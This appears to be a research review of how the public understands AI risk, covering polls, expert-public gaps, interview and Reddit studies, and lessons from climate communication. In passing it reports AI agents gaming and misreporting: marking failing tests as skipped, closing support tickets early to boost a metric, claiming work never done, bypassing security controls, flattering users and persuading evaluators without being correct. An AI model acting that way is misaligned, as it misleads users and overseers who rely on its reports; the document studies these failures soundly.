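When a survey makes people choose between two goals, they can seem not to care about the one they didn't choose. Reuters/Ipsos asked which mattered more, and 73 percent chose developing AI safely while 23 percent chose keeping a lead over other countries. AP-NORC let people rate each goal separately, and Fortune reports that slightly under half thought competing with China was highly important, roughly twice the share who chose keeping a lead in the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

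Answers to questions about trust may also depend on who is in charge. In August 2024, under a Democratic president, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, according to *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). By February 2026, under a Republican president, Democrats had become the more skeptical party, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. Overall distrust rose only from 62 to 67 percent. The question seems to measure people's opinion of the administration as well as of regulation.

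Distrust of companies was steadier, at 59 percent in both Pew surveys. Quinnipiac found much higher distrust, at 74 percent, but it asked about the leaders of AI companies, while Pew asked about American companies' ability to develop and use AI responsibly. The higher figure could reflect a dislike of particular executives, the summer's incidents or both.

### Who thinks of AI without a prompt

Without mentioning AI, the Existential Risk Observatory asks people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century. A person counts as aware of the risk if any of their answers is AI or something similar. "Robots" and "computers" qualify, but "technology" does not.

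| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| Latest | 24% |

Each survey had 300 American participants, so the margin of error for the difference between two surveys is about 6 points. The rise from 12 to 15 percent could be chance, but sampling error would not easily explain the latest rise of 9 points, to 24 percent. Otto calls the method rough, because some participants don't take the questions seriously or contradict themselves, and trusts the upward trend more than the 24 percent figure.

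That figure is still far below Quinnipiac's 73 percent. The main reason is probably that many people who find the danger plausible when a pollster raises it don't think of it on their own. This matters to campaigners because a voter who never thinks of a risk is unlikely to ask a candidate about it.

"Aware" is also a loose label. It covers someone who lists AI third but gives it one chance in a million, but not someone who knows the arguments well and ranks AI fourth, after nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic. The participants came from Prolific, whose users tend to know more about technology than the general public, so the share of all Americans who would name AI may be lower.

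### What people know about AI failures

The Carnegie Mellon survey by Li and colleagues comes closer to measuring understanding. In August 2025 they recruited 960 Americans through Prolific and gave each one of 24 scenarios about Waso, the fictional chatbot. Two scenarios covered each of 12 failure modes.

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating falsehoods as facts) | Waso cites a property law that doesn't exist |
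| Failure of commonsense reasoning | Waso finds no African country that starts with K |
| Failure of safety guardrails | Waso refuses to write any story with a child in it |
| Failure to comply with contextual norms | Waso answers a request for a summary with gibberish |
| Problematic data collection and use | Waso gives out a real person's phone number |
| Data quality issues | Waso changes a female executive's pronouns to "he" |
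| Lack of transparency about capabilities | A "robot veterinarian" recommends euthanasia for a dog with diarrhea |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | Students hand in essays that Waso wrote |
| Malicious use | A journalist uses Waso to invent a fatal train accident |
| Improper use | A lawyer files Waso's text without checking it |
| Unanticipated use | A teacher asks Waso whether students used AI |
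| Contested use | A celebrity says that compromising photographs are deepfakes |

Eight specialists, seven of them graduate students, checked the 24 scenarios, and four of them reviewed each one. For 21 scenarios, at least three of the four accepted the intended failure mode. So even trained people sometimes disagreed about why a simple chatbot had failed.

Half the participants read only the beginning of a scenario, such as a request for nut-free recipes, and wrote down something that could go wrong. The most common answers were poor or unsatisfactory output (27.8 percent) and hallucination (26.7 percent). Participants rarely mentioned malicious use, the way developers collect data, unclear information about what a system can do, or uses that developers had not anticipated. Li and colleagues conclude that people notice failures in a chatbot's answers but are often unaware of those that begin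 earlier, in design and release.

The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but the second goes too far. The question asked for only one thing that could go wrong, so someone cooking for a friend with an allergy would sensibly mention nuts rather than training data, even if they knew about both. Most scenarios also made the participant the user, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may have discouraged people from imagining a malicious user. To show that people don't know about a failure, the researchers would have to follow the open question with a direct question about that failure, as mental models interviewers do.

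The participants' general opinions are better evidence of a gap. When they explained what they thought of AI's capabilities, 54.8 percent wrote only positive things. One called AI "non biased and fact based". On its impact, 42.9 percent wrote only positive things. The most common complaints were job losses (12.8 percent), environmental damage (11.6 percent) and the loss of creativity or critical thinking (10.4 percent). The coders had a category for human extinction, but it was not among the most common answers.

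The other half of the participants read the whole scenario, including the failure, and judged how likely something similar was in real life. Everyone who read about students handing in AI-written essays called it very likely, but only one person said so about the gibberish. Most people thought most of the failures were at least somewhat likely. An earlier study cited by Li and colleagues found the opposite for most of the risks it asked about. Li and colleagues suggest that concrete stories made the dangers easier to believe. That would be another effect of wording, though the two studies didn't ask about the same dangers.

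The consequences people expected depended more on the situation than on the type of failure. Leaving out Kenya and suggesting a cereal with nuts are both failures of commonsense reasoning, but participants expected the first to waste time or create false beliefs and the second to cause injury. They mostly expected the same consequences whether or not they had read how Waso failed. This is reasonable, but it suggests that people who learn about a failure in one setting may not recognize it in another.

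When asked who should address the potential harms, 48.9 percent of participants named governments and regulators, 46.7 percent AI companies, 11.6 percent users, and 7.1 percent the general public. Many named more than one group. Few mentioned researchers or outside auditors, although independent inspection is one of the main remedies that specialists propose. Only a minority held individual users responsible, as one of the mistaken explanations of the false police tip does, but participants were asked who should fix AI's problems in general, not who caused a particular one.

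The survey's most important limit for understanding beliefs about misalignment is that none of its 12 failures is a system pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Alignment is mentioned only in the coding instructions, as an example under "Generic AI failure", a category for answers that fit nowhere else. Waso also only answers requests and never acts on its own. The survey therefore can't show how many people understand reward hacking, or whether they would recognize it in an agent.

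Researchers could fill the gap with one more pair of scenarios. For example, a user might ask Waso to reduce the number of unread emails to zero, and Waso might delete them all. Participants would then explain why this happened and say whether a more capable version would be more or less likely to do it. Someone who attributes every failure to a lack of skill would expect improvement, while someone who sees that Waso met the target without doing what the user wanted might not.

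The sample also included an unusually high share of AI users. About 93 percent of participants used at least one generative AI tool, and 85 percent used ChatGPT, compared with 34 percent of American adults in a 2025 Pew survey. The recruitment notice mentioned generative AI, which may have attracted enthusiasts. These participants seldom mentioned problems behind the scenes, and the wider public may mention them even less often. However, the few participants who didn't use AI raised data collection more often than users did.

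### Where experts and the public differ

Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany compared the views of 1,110 members of the public with those of 119 academic AI experts. Their 71 short scenarios included AI that "creates many jobs" and AI that "considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated how likely 15 of the scenarios were within ten years, how risky and useful they would be, and whether they would be good or bad overall.

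The experts expected more of the scenarios to come true, saw less risk and more benefit in them, and liked them better. They also gave risk less weight. In the public's overall judgments, risk counted about half as much as benefit, and in the experts' judgments about a third as much. A simple version is

overall value = benefit − *w* × risk

where *w* is 1/2 for the public and 1/3 for the experts. Suppose, with invented scores, that everyone agrees a new use of AI has a benefit of 2 and a risk of 5. The public's value is −0.5 and the experts' is about +0.3, so the two groups would reach opposite verdicts without disagreeing about a single fact. A leaflet that corrected factual mistakes would not remove this difference.

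The study is better at comparing the groups overall than on any one scenario, because each person rated only 15 scenarios and so an average of about 25 experts rated each one. Brauner and colleagues dropped a question about risk to society because the answers so closely matched those about personal risk. People may see the two risks as nearly the same, or they may have been expressing a general feeling about each scenario twice.

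A larger American comparison, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), used 2024 surveys of 5,410 adults and 1,013 people who had written papers for or presented at AI conferences.

| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
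| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |
| AI would drive people around better than human drivers | 19% | 51% |
| There will be fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |

The public and the experts agree about inaccurate information and bias. The public is more worried about jobs in general, but experts are more likely to expect truck drivers to lose work, probably because far more of them think AI can drive well. So the public does not exaggerate every danger. People who underestimate what a system can do may also underestimate the harm it could cause.

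Expert opinion depends on which experts answer. Sixty-three percent of male experts and 36 percent of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those in private business. McClain and colleagues warn that their expert results represent only the people who responded. The specific worries they compare, such as impersonation and misuse of data, do not include systems pursuing unintended goals, so the comparison doesn't show whether experts understand or fear misalignment more than the public does.

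### The reasoning behind an answer

None of these polls can show why people answered as they did. Suppose four people tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned about human survival. One imagines a machine that becomes conscious and hates people, another imagines a terrorist using a chatbot to design a virus, a third knows that training can reward the wrong behavior, and a fourth distrusts anything technology companies make. Quinnipiac records the same answer for all four, though they would expect different things from the next AI system and support different remedies.

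Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press for its story on the AP-NORC poll that he feared losing his job to trucks that drive themselves day and night. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, which he said people relate to, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His answers combined a realistic economic worry, an image from fiction and a feeling of powerlessness. The percentage of people who think AI is developing too fast doesn't show any of these.

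In the Quinnipiac survey, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Since 73 percent were concerned about human survival, at least 59 percent were both concerned and in favor of the standards (73 + 86 − 100), so most worried people still wanted rules. But people can support a rule while expecting companies to evade it, and none of the questions above measured how much people thought the standards would reduce the danger.

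## What interviews show about how people explain AI misbehavior

Interviewers can ask people why they think an AI system misbehaved, a question pollsters leave out. Researchers have rarely asked it. Most of the evidence comes from interviews about AI in general, short written answers, and Reddit posts.

### Interviews about AI in general

For *Reflection of Its Creators*, Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) at the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) interviewed 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts. They opened with a broad question, as in a mental models interview, asking what people think of when they hear "artificial intelligence". They also asked what AI does well and badly, whether people trust it, what it will be able to do and what worries them.

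Jensen and colleagues found that experts and the public held similar views of AI but expressed them slightly differently. Both groups described AI by comparing it with humans, using the traits they think set humans apart. They also saw AI as something people make and use, so they talked about the ethics of its makers and users.

This agreement may not extend to the rest of the country, because 20 of the 25 members of the public had at least a bachelor's degree and none was 60 or older. Jensen and colleagues also didn't ask people to explain a failure in any of their published questions. People who agree that AI lacks human judgment may still have different explanations for why an agent sent the police a false tip.

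Ho and Goh (2025), in *Explicating multiple dimensions of public's and technology developers' mental models of risks*, studied a narrower subject, AI in self-driving cars. They held seven focus groups in Singapore with drivers, non-drivers and technology developers, and mapped the risks and benefits that people mentioned. Everyone saw benefits in transport services that use such cars, but there were notable differences over the risks of the technology itself and its effects on society. A gap analysis would start with the differences over the technology. Because these were focus groups rather than individual interviews, each group may look more united than it was. It is also much harder to tell when a chatbot has gone wrong than when a self-driving car has, because the car has one clear task and anyone can recognize a crash.

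### Wrong answers, flattery and disobedient agents

In the fall of 2025, Shoufan and Esmaeil asked 63 senior computer engineering students in the United Arab Emirates to write about AI hallucination (*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, 2026). The students gave examples, described how they spot it, and said whether they knew why it happens. Fifty-two offered an explanation, though nine of them weren't sure of it. Most pointed to the way these systems generate text, often adding that a model predicts the next word. Others blamed the training data, a badly written request or a bug, and some thought the model searches a database.

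If future computer engineers hold these misconceptions, other people are probably at least as likely to hold them. The correct answers are less reliable evidence of what the students believe, because they wrote online, under their own names, for their university, and could look things up. One wrote, "upon doing some research, I found". A student who has just read that chatbots predict words may still picture a database when deciding whether to trust one.

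Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how Reddit users talk about chatbots that flatter people and agree with everything. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Users offered several explanations without being asked. Some thought that human raters had rewarded agreeable answers during training. Others thought the chatbot had copied people-pleasing from human writing, that OpenAI wanted to keep its customers hooked, or that users had caused the flattery themselves.

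Noshin and colleagues counted keywords and found that only about 0.05 percent of the discussion mentioned training on human ratings. More people may know about this training than that figure suggests, because keyword counts miss people who describe the idea in other words, and much of the discussion wasn't about causes.

For agents, the best source is Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. They sorted these failures into 23 types, such as ignoring an instruction, reporting work the agent never did, and bypassing a security control. In July and August 2026 they showed five short scenarios to each of 73 experienced users, 45 percent of them in software engineering. The users said whether something similar had happened to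 them and what they would do about it. Mittal and colleagues did not ask them why the agent had misbehaved, so the remedies they proposed are the main clue to what they thought the cause was.

Before reading any scenarios, participants were asked to recall a time an agent had failed them. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 types. After reading the scenarios, at least one person recognized each type. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. So people may hold beliefs that they don't mention in an open interview.

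The explanations in these studies mostly fall into four types: the machine did what somebody told it to do, it repeated bad data, it malfunctioned, or it became conscious and acted on its own.

### "Somebody told it to"

People who blame instructions for AI misbehavior disagree about whose instructions are at fault. Some Reddit users thought flattery was company policy, and one pointed to hidden instructions telling ChatGPT to "match the user's vibe". Others blamed the user. Both views fit the NIST interviewees' picture of AI as something people make and use.

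Much of this is true. Developers do choose what to reward, and the wording of a question does change the answer. One Reddit user noticed that the AI gave an alarming reply when they mentioned feeling unwell and asked whether bananas cause allergies, but a balanced reply when they asked a neutral question about bananas.

The mistake is to expect a machine to follow clear instructions and do nothing it wasn't told to do. Ignoring an explicit instruction was the second most common failure in the Reddit posts about agents, at 13 percent. Yet when participants said how they would prevent failures, their most common answer was to change the instructions (36 percent). This is partly because users can rewrite a request but can't retrain a model. Changing the instructions may also work better than it used to. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of reported failures in which agents departed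 from instructions or expected plans fell from 31 to 21 percent, though a rise in other complaints could also have lowered that share.

A company that accepted the same explanation might delete the bad instruction. That would end the flattery if the instruction caused it, but the model could keep flattering users if it learned to do so because raters preferred agreeable answers.

### "It learned from bad data"

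In twenty of their comments, students blamed the training data, and in half of those they pointed to gaps in it. A Reddit user wrote that flattery was "entirely in the training data" because people value agreeableness more than accuracy.

This explanation is right about the hiring tool that learns from a company's biased decisions. It is also partly right about some cases of misalignment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by an international group of experts, describes how researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The training data was accurate but too uniform, and more varied examples might have taught the agent the right goal.

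Clean, complete data might not stop AI misbehavior, though people who blame bad data will expect it to. In another experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct, without becoming more correct. The feedback rewarded persuasion, so cleaning the training data would not fix the problem, and inspecting only that data would not reveal it.

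The students who imagined a database made a different mistake. One wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data". Models themselves don't do this, but many chatbots now also search the web, so someone who sees links under an answer has good reason to think of a search engine.

### "It malfunctioned"

Another student suspected errors in the code. Members of the public make similar guesses. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a post on Punya Mishra's blog, describes a survey in which 18 percent thought "hallucination" meant that the system was overwhelmed by too many questions. Another 21 percent thought it meant that the AI was creating images in its mind, probably because of the word itself. People who didn't use AI were slightly more likely than users to know the real meaning (52 percent against 49 percent), so people don't seem to learn it just by using a chatbot.

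The software around a model sometimes breaks, and some beliefs that sound confused are close to the truth. Shoufan and Esmaeil list as a misconception one student's belief that chatbots hallucinate "when tokens get very large" (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads). But they also cite research in which performance on long reasoning tasks fell from 72 to 31 percent. The student may have meant that chatbots do worse in long conversations, which would make the belief vague rather than wrong.

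Someone who sees AI misbehavior as a malfunction will want a patch, and will expect the next, more capable version to behave better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that tells a joke about death to a user who is at a funeral. This is a mistake rather than misalignment, because the harm depends on where the user is, which the system had no way of knowing. Misalignment is caused by something in the system or its training that the designers would not endorse.

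An interviewer could ask whether the agent would have acted differently if it had known more. When one Reddit user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, it marked them to be skipped. More information about the tests might not have changed what it did, because skipping them satisfied the request.

### "It woke up"

Experience seems to affect whether people think a misbehaving AI has malfunctioned or is acting on its own will. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of how people reacted to chatbots that produced nonsense. People with a computing background or a lot of practice treated it as an error and carried on. Novices thought the machine was acting on its own, found this uncanny and became more afraid of AI in general.

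The experienced users were right that the nonsense was an error. But their habit of seeing an error and carrying on could mislead them if an agent bypassed a security control to finish a job. The novices' explanation at least allows for a system doing something nobody told it to do, and for a more capable system being more dangerous.

Explaining AI misbehavior by consciousness or hatred is a weakness. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) separates the idea that a system acts by itself from the idea that it feels, which stories about AI tend to merge. The Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, says the danger comes "not from AI's potential malevolence or consciousness, but from its competence". *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of people who signed the letter, quotes this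 statement.

People who expect AI to go wrong by becoming conscious will tend to look for signs of feeling. They may relax if they hear that there are none, as some participants in the FrameWorks research did. They may also want to ban machines that could become conscious, or switch off any that seem to be, but neither remedy would change what developers reward.

Coders should be careful when interpreting this kind of talk. Peters (2026) points out in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* that the same words can express anything from pretense to delusion. Someone who says that a chatbot "wanted to trick me" may mean it no more literally than a driver who says that the car doesn't want to start. Specialists talk this way too, and those who responded to Saeri and colleagues disagreed about whether an AI system has goals at all. Unlike researchers reading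 old Reddit posts, interviewers can ask people what they mean.

### "It learned to boost this metric"

A few people gave explanations close to the specialists'. One Reddit user had judged a customer support agent by how quickly it resolved requests for help. The agent began marking requests as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. In the researchers' paraphrase, the user wrote that the agent "learned to boost this metric". The user, who had chosen the metric and could see what it left out, had correctly described reward hacking.

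Such reports were rare. Mittal and colleagues put 1.9 percent of the failures reported on Reddit in this category, and only four of the 17 people who rated it had experienced it. With so few raters, the true share among similar users could be anywhere from about 7 to 50 percent. Users may also miss many cases, since an agent that games a measure looks successful.

### Where the gaps are

The table below compares what people said with the main parts of an expert account. It draws on separate studies of different people, systems and questions, and no panel of specialists has checked it.

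| Part of the expert account | What specialists say | What people said or did | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Developers may reward something that only partly matches what they want | Few Reddit users mentioned human ratings; some students wrote that a chatbot has to give an answer | Mostly missing |
| Learned behavior | A model picks up general habits, which can carry over badly to new situations | Some students said the model looks up stored data | Wrong |
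| Learned behavior | Same | Some students said the model doesn't understand what it writes | Vague |
| Testing | Developers test a model before release, but the tests can miss things | None of the main explanations for hallucination or flattery mentioned it | Missing |
| Deployment | The harm an agent can do depends on what it can reach | Agent users favored new instructions, and turned to permissions mainly when an agent had overstepped its authority | Vague |
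| Monitoring | Somebody has to check what the system actually did | Some students asked the chatbot how confident it was | Wrong |

"Missing" is the least certain label, because people recall so little without a prompt. It is especially doubtful for testing, since nobody asked the students or the Reddit users what developers do before release. The survey by Li and colleagues gives it a little support there, because participants also rarely mentioned a company's failure to make clear what its system can and can't do.

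The entry for the training signal may be the most important, because the other explanations go wrong without it. A student who writes that a chatbot "has to give an answer" is close, but hasn't said what rewards this behavior. If training gives points for correct answers and none for "I don't know", a chatbot scores higher on average by guessing.

The entry for monitoring is better supported. More than half of the students' comments on spotting hallucinations described relying on a sense that an answer was illogical or odd, although some of the same students had noticed that chatbots can be convincingly wrong. Reading a model's written reasoning may not help much. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read such reasoning and tried to identify which steps depended on which. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.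 Even when large majorities agreed on an answer, it was right only 40 percent of the time.

Across the 23 types of failure, agent users tended to expect the more severe ones to be harder to notice (ρ = −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible. People with experience of a failure may have learned to handle it, or they may have noticed only the mild cases. They also favored practical remedies, such as giving new instructions and checking the work by hand, while people who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest limiting the agent's permissions. Those limits would still work when nobody notices the failure, so they may be the better remedy for severe cases.

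The five parts also leave out the reasons companies build and release systems so quickly. Struckman and Kupiec heard from 37 people who had signed the 2023 letter, 21 of them in interviews. Several blamed competition between companies, and others worried about poor engineering or bad actors. Most did not expect the apocalypse described in parts of the letter. Their answers are more than three years old and come only from people willing to sign, but they show that specialists also use several explanations at once. A Reddit user who calls flattery a business decision is describing the same commercial pressure, and a coder could not classify that remark using a diagram that begins with training.

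### The study nobody has done

No published study appears to have applied the full mental models method to misalignment. The NIST team asked experts and the public almost the same questions, but about AI in general. The survey by Li and colleagues covered failures, but not misalignment. Shoufan and Esmaeil identified misconceptions and recommended correcting them, but didn't write or test a lesson.

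Researchers are also still working out how to do such interviews. The workshop paper *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) argues that generative and agentic AI may make mental models harder to form and to study, because the systems are opaque, adapt, and increasingly act for the user across files, applications and the web.

A first study could be small. Interviewers could tell 15 to 25 people about the customer support agent, then ask why it closed the requests early and what a more capable version would do. They could then reveal that the agent had been judged on speed during training and ask for the prediction again. If people who had blamed a bug or bad data changed their prediction, this fact would be what they had been missing; otherwise, they would need to learn more than this.

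## Which explanations improve understanding

Telling people that AI is dangerous takes one sentence. Explaining how training can produce an agent that closes support requests too early takes longer, and is worthwhile only if readers learn something the warning wouldn't have taught them. Researchers have seldom compared the two for AI. The best evidence comes from climate change, which most people accept as a danger but very few can explain.

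### How the planet warms, in 400 words

Ranney and Clark surveyed 270 people in San Diego parks and community college classes for *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (2016). Eighty percent accepted that the planet was warming, but only 12 percent mentioned gases that trap heat. Seventy-four percent blamed damage to the ozone layer, the same confusion interviewers had found in the early 1990s. Nobody gave the core of the explanation. Sunlight arrives mostly as visible light, and the ground sends the energy back as infrared light. Greenhouse gases absorb infrared light, so adding more of them slows the energy's escape and the planet warms.

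Ranney and Clark then wrote a 400-word explanation that people can read in under two minutes. Among 126 students at two universities, scores on its three main ideas rose from 19–27 percent to 48–63 percent. In two more experiments, the readers returned some days later.

| Readers | Measure | Before | Right after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Berkeley students | Knowledge (0–9) | 3.8 | 6.5 | 6.3, after about 4 days |
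| Same | Acceptance of global warming (1–9) | 6.20 | 6.54 | 6.44 |
| 38 online workers | Knowledge (0–9) | 1.9 | 4.8 | 3.9, after about 5.5 days |
| Same | Acceptance (1–9) | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

People learned a lot, and their opinions changed slightly. Much of the learning lasted for several days, though only 28 of the 38 online workers took the last test.

A longer experiment with 63 high school students measured how much they forgot. The students had three 15-minute lessons on the mechanism in one week. In each lesson they also guessed two statistics and then learned the true figures. One group's statistics were about climate change, and the other's were equally surprising but unrelated. Three days after the lessons, both groups had improved by about one point on a four-point test of the mechanism. After 34 days, the group with climate statistics was still 0.8 points above its starting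 score, while the other group was only 0.3 points above. In a lesson on AI agents, people could similarly guess how long Anthropic took to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and then learn the answer.

Statistics can also change opinions without any explanation. When 38 people guessed and then learned seven figures about climate change, their average acceptance rose from 6.4 to 6.8, slightly more than after the 400-word text. They also rated their own knowledge lower, at 4.2 instead of 5.2, presumably because their guesses had been so far off. In the last experiment, Ranney and Clark showed people accurate but misleading figures, such as a slight cooling between 1940 and 1975, and their acceptance fell. So a rise in acceptance doesn't show that people have understood anything.

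Ranney and Clark also argue against the view, which they associate with Kahan, that group loyalty overwhelms scientific information. Among the online workers, the explanation increased acceptance about as much for conservatives as for liberals (r = −0.03). But with 38 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.29, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

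### Explaining the cause or describing the damage

*Increasing People's Acceptance of Anthropogenic Climate Change with Scientific Facts* (Taube, Ranney and colleagues, 2023), a German study, is the closest test of whether an explanation teaches more than a warning. It randomly assigned 219 people to watch a four-minute video on the mechanism of global warming, a video on its consequences in Germany and Bangladesh, or no video.

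| Group | Knowledge of the mechanism afterward (0–9) | Gain in acceptance that humans cause climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism video | 6.09 | 0.20 |
| Consequences video | 2.93 | 0.21 |
| No video | 2.37 | 0.03 |

Only the mechanism video taught people how warming works, but acceptance rose just as much after the consequences video. A researcher who measured only acceptance would have judged the two videos equally good. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the consequences video, because nobody tested what people learned about consequences. The videos also differed in style, and the three groups' gains in acceptance did not differ significantly.

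In an earlier experiment with 178 people, Taube and colleagues found that understanding could improve without a change in opinion. People who read the 400-word text scored 4.57 on the knowledge test, compared with 2.17 for people who read about something else. But average acceptance that humans cause climate change was almost the same in both groups, at 7.00 and 6.97 out of 9. Many of the volunteers already accepted this, so there was limited room for a gain.

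A third group in that experiment read a version that used the greenhouse comparison but left out the details about light. They scored 3.38, gaining about half as much as those who read the full explanation. Some of the shortfall was to be expected because the test asked about light. But a metaphor can evidently teach part of a mechanism, and researchers can measure how much. The FrameWorks Institute's published results for its AI metaphors, by contrast, show only how much people agreed with statements.

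People also have to choose to read an explanation. In their final study, Taube and colleagues let 269 Americans choose a one- to five-minute video on the mechanism, or no video. People's existing attitudes to the environment helped explain how much they chose to watch. Some experiments avoid this problem by assigning everyone a text, which a campaign can't do.

### Stating the mistake and replacing it

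A reader can learn a correct explanation and still keep the old belief alongside it. Refutation texts are meant to prevent this. They state a misconception, say it is wrong, and give the correct account, usually with an explanation. For AI, such a text might begin, "Many people think an AI system has to be conscious to do something its makers didn't want, but this is false." It could then describe how an agent rewarded for each support request it closes might learn to close requests before resolving them.

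*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies with more than 10,000 participants. Readers of refutation texts had more accurate beliefs than readers of other texts on the same subjects, by 0.37 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 64 percent of readers of the other texts. The results varied enough that the ordinary text could do better in some future studies, and none of the 26 characteristics examined explained the variation.

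Refutation texts had no significant effect on attitudes or emotions, though only seven studies measured each. They are useful for correcting a specific belief, but there is little evidence that they make people like or fear a technology more.

Mason and Geller, in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions* (2025), isolated the effect of refuting a misconception. They gave 95 undergraduates short texts on six scientific misconceptions. The refutation texts and the ordinary texts had nearly the same wording, but only the refutation texts mentioned the misconception.

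| Share who called the misconception true | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation text | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Ordinary text | 66% | 40% | 45% |

The ordinary explanation worked fairly well, and adding a few sentences of refutation made it work better. Most of the benefit remained after two weeks. Mason and Geller note that earlier studies had mixed results on how long such effects last, and that in some of them people went back to their old beliefs.

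Surprise seems to help students reject misconceptions. Among students who had held a misconception, each additional point of surprise on a five-point scale was associated with nearly three times the odds of rejecting it right after reading, and nearly twice the odds two weeks later. This is only a correlation, but it fits the high school experiment, in which students guessed before they learned the answer.

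These results appear to conflict with the advice of Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, who warn communicators against "myths vs. facts" brochures because readers may remember the myths. Refutation texts may work better because they give readers a reason to reject a belief and something to replace it with, whereas readers of a brochure have to remember which sentences were marked "false." It also matters how many readers hold the misconception. About six in ten of Mason and Geller's students believed each one beforehand. When a survey shows that only one reader in twenty holds a belief, it is still safer to state the correct account and leave the mistake out.

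Mason and Geller's test has its own weakness, because the students only marked statements as true or false. Someone can learn to mark "AI must be conscious to do harm" as false without understanding how an AI that isn't conscious could do harm.

### Arguments for extinction risk

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports on a 2024 poll of around 570 Americans by Katja Grace and Nathan Young, which Grace calls "small and scrappy". Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or a substantial loss of power, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated the chance again.

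In the main round, with 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The Existential Risk Observatory and the organizers of the Harvard book event reported much larger rises, but their participants had spent longer on the subject or had chosen to hear about it.

In the first round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments below each argument. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 didn't change it. In later rounds, without the counterarguments, people raised their estimates overall. The rounds weren't a randomized comparison, but the reversal is large. It is a problem for anyone who measures success by how concerned readers are, because a message that gives both sides of a contested forecast may leave them less worried than one that gives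 only the alarming side.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. Grace and Young introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only explained that AI might contribute a lot to music. People ranked it third most compelling, though it came third from last at raising their estimates. One person rated an argument four out of five for being compelling, then lowered their estimate from 26 percent to zero. How compelling people find an argument is evidently a poor guide to whether it changed their minds, and an even poorer guide to whether they understood it.

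The ranking of the arguments doesn't settle whether explanations work better than assertions. The argument from expert opinion, which comes closest to a bare assertion of danger, did worst. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did best, ahead of those about hostile or competing new agents. But the expert argument included 5 percent as an example of experts' estimates, while the average participant started at 24 percent. As a reader of the post suggested, people may simply have moved toward the lower number. The survey included a question about whether people understood each argument, but no test of their understanding.

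### Stories about the reader's own life

People may grasp an abstract danger more easily if they imagine it happening to them. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a system that helps people write stories in which they face such a danger. A participant answers questions about their life, and the system drafts an opening in which an event disrupts that life. The participant continues the story for six or seven minutes, and a language model suggests the next few words whenever they pause.

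The two experiments were about cuts in science funding and a cyberattack on satellites, not AI misbehavior. In the first, with 1,007 Americans, some participants used the system to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of the cuts. In the second, with 894 people, some used it to write about the cyberattack. Comparison groups either read an expert's story on the topic or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

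| Effect of writing one's own story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Risk feels close, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Risk feels close, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10, not significant | 0.67 |

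The stories reliably made risks feel close, and changed policy opinions much more for satellites, which people probably had fewer settled views about. The same might be true of AI agents. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured these effects only once, right after the writing, and didn't test whether people understood the risks any better.

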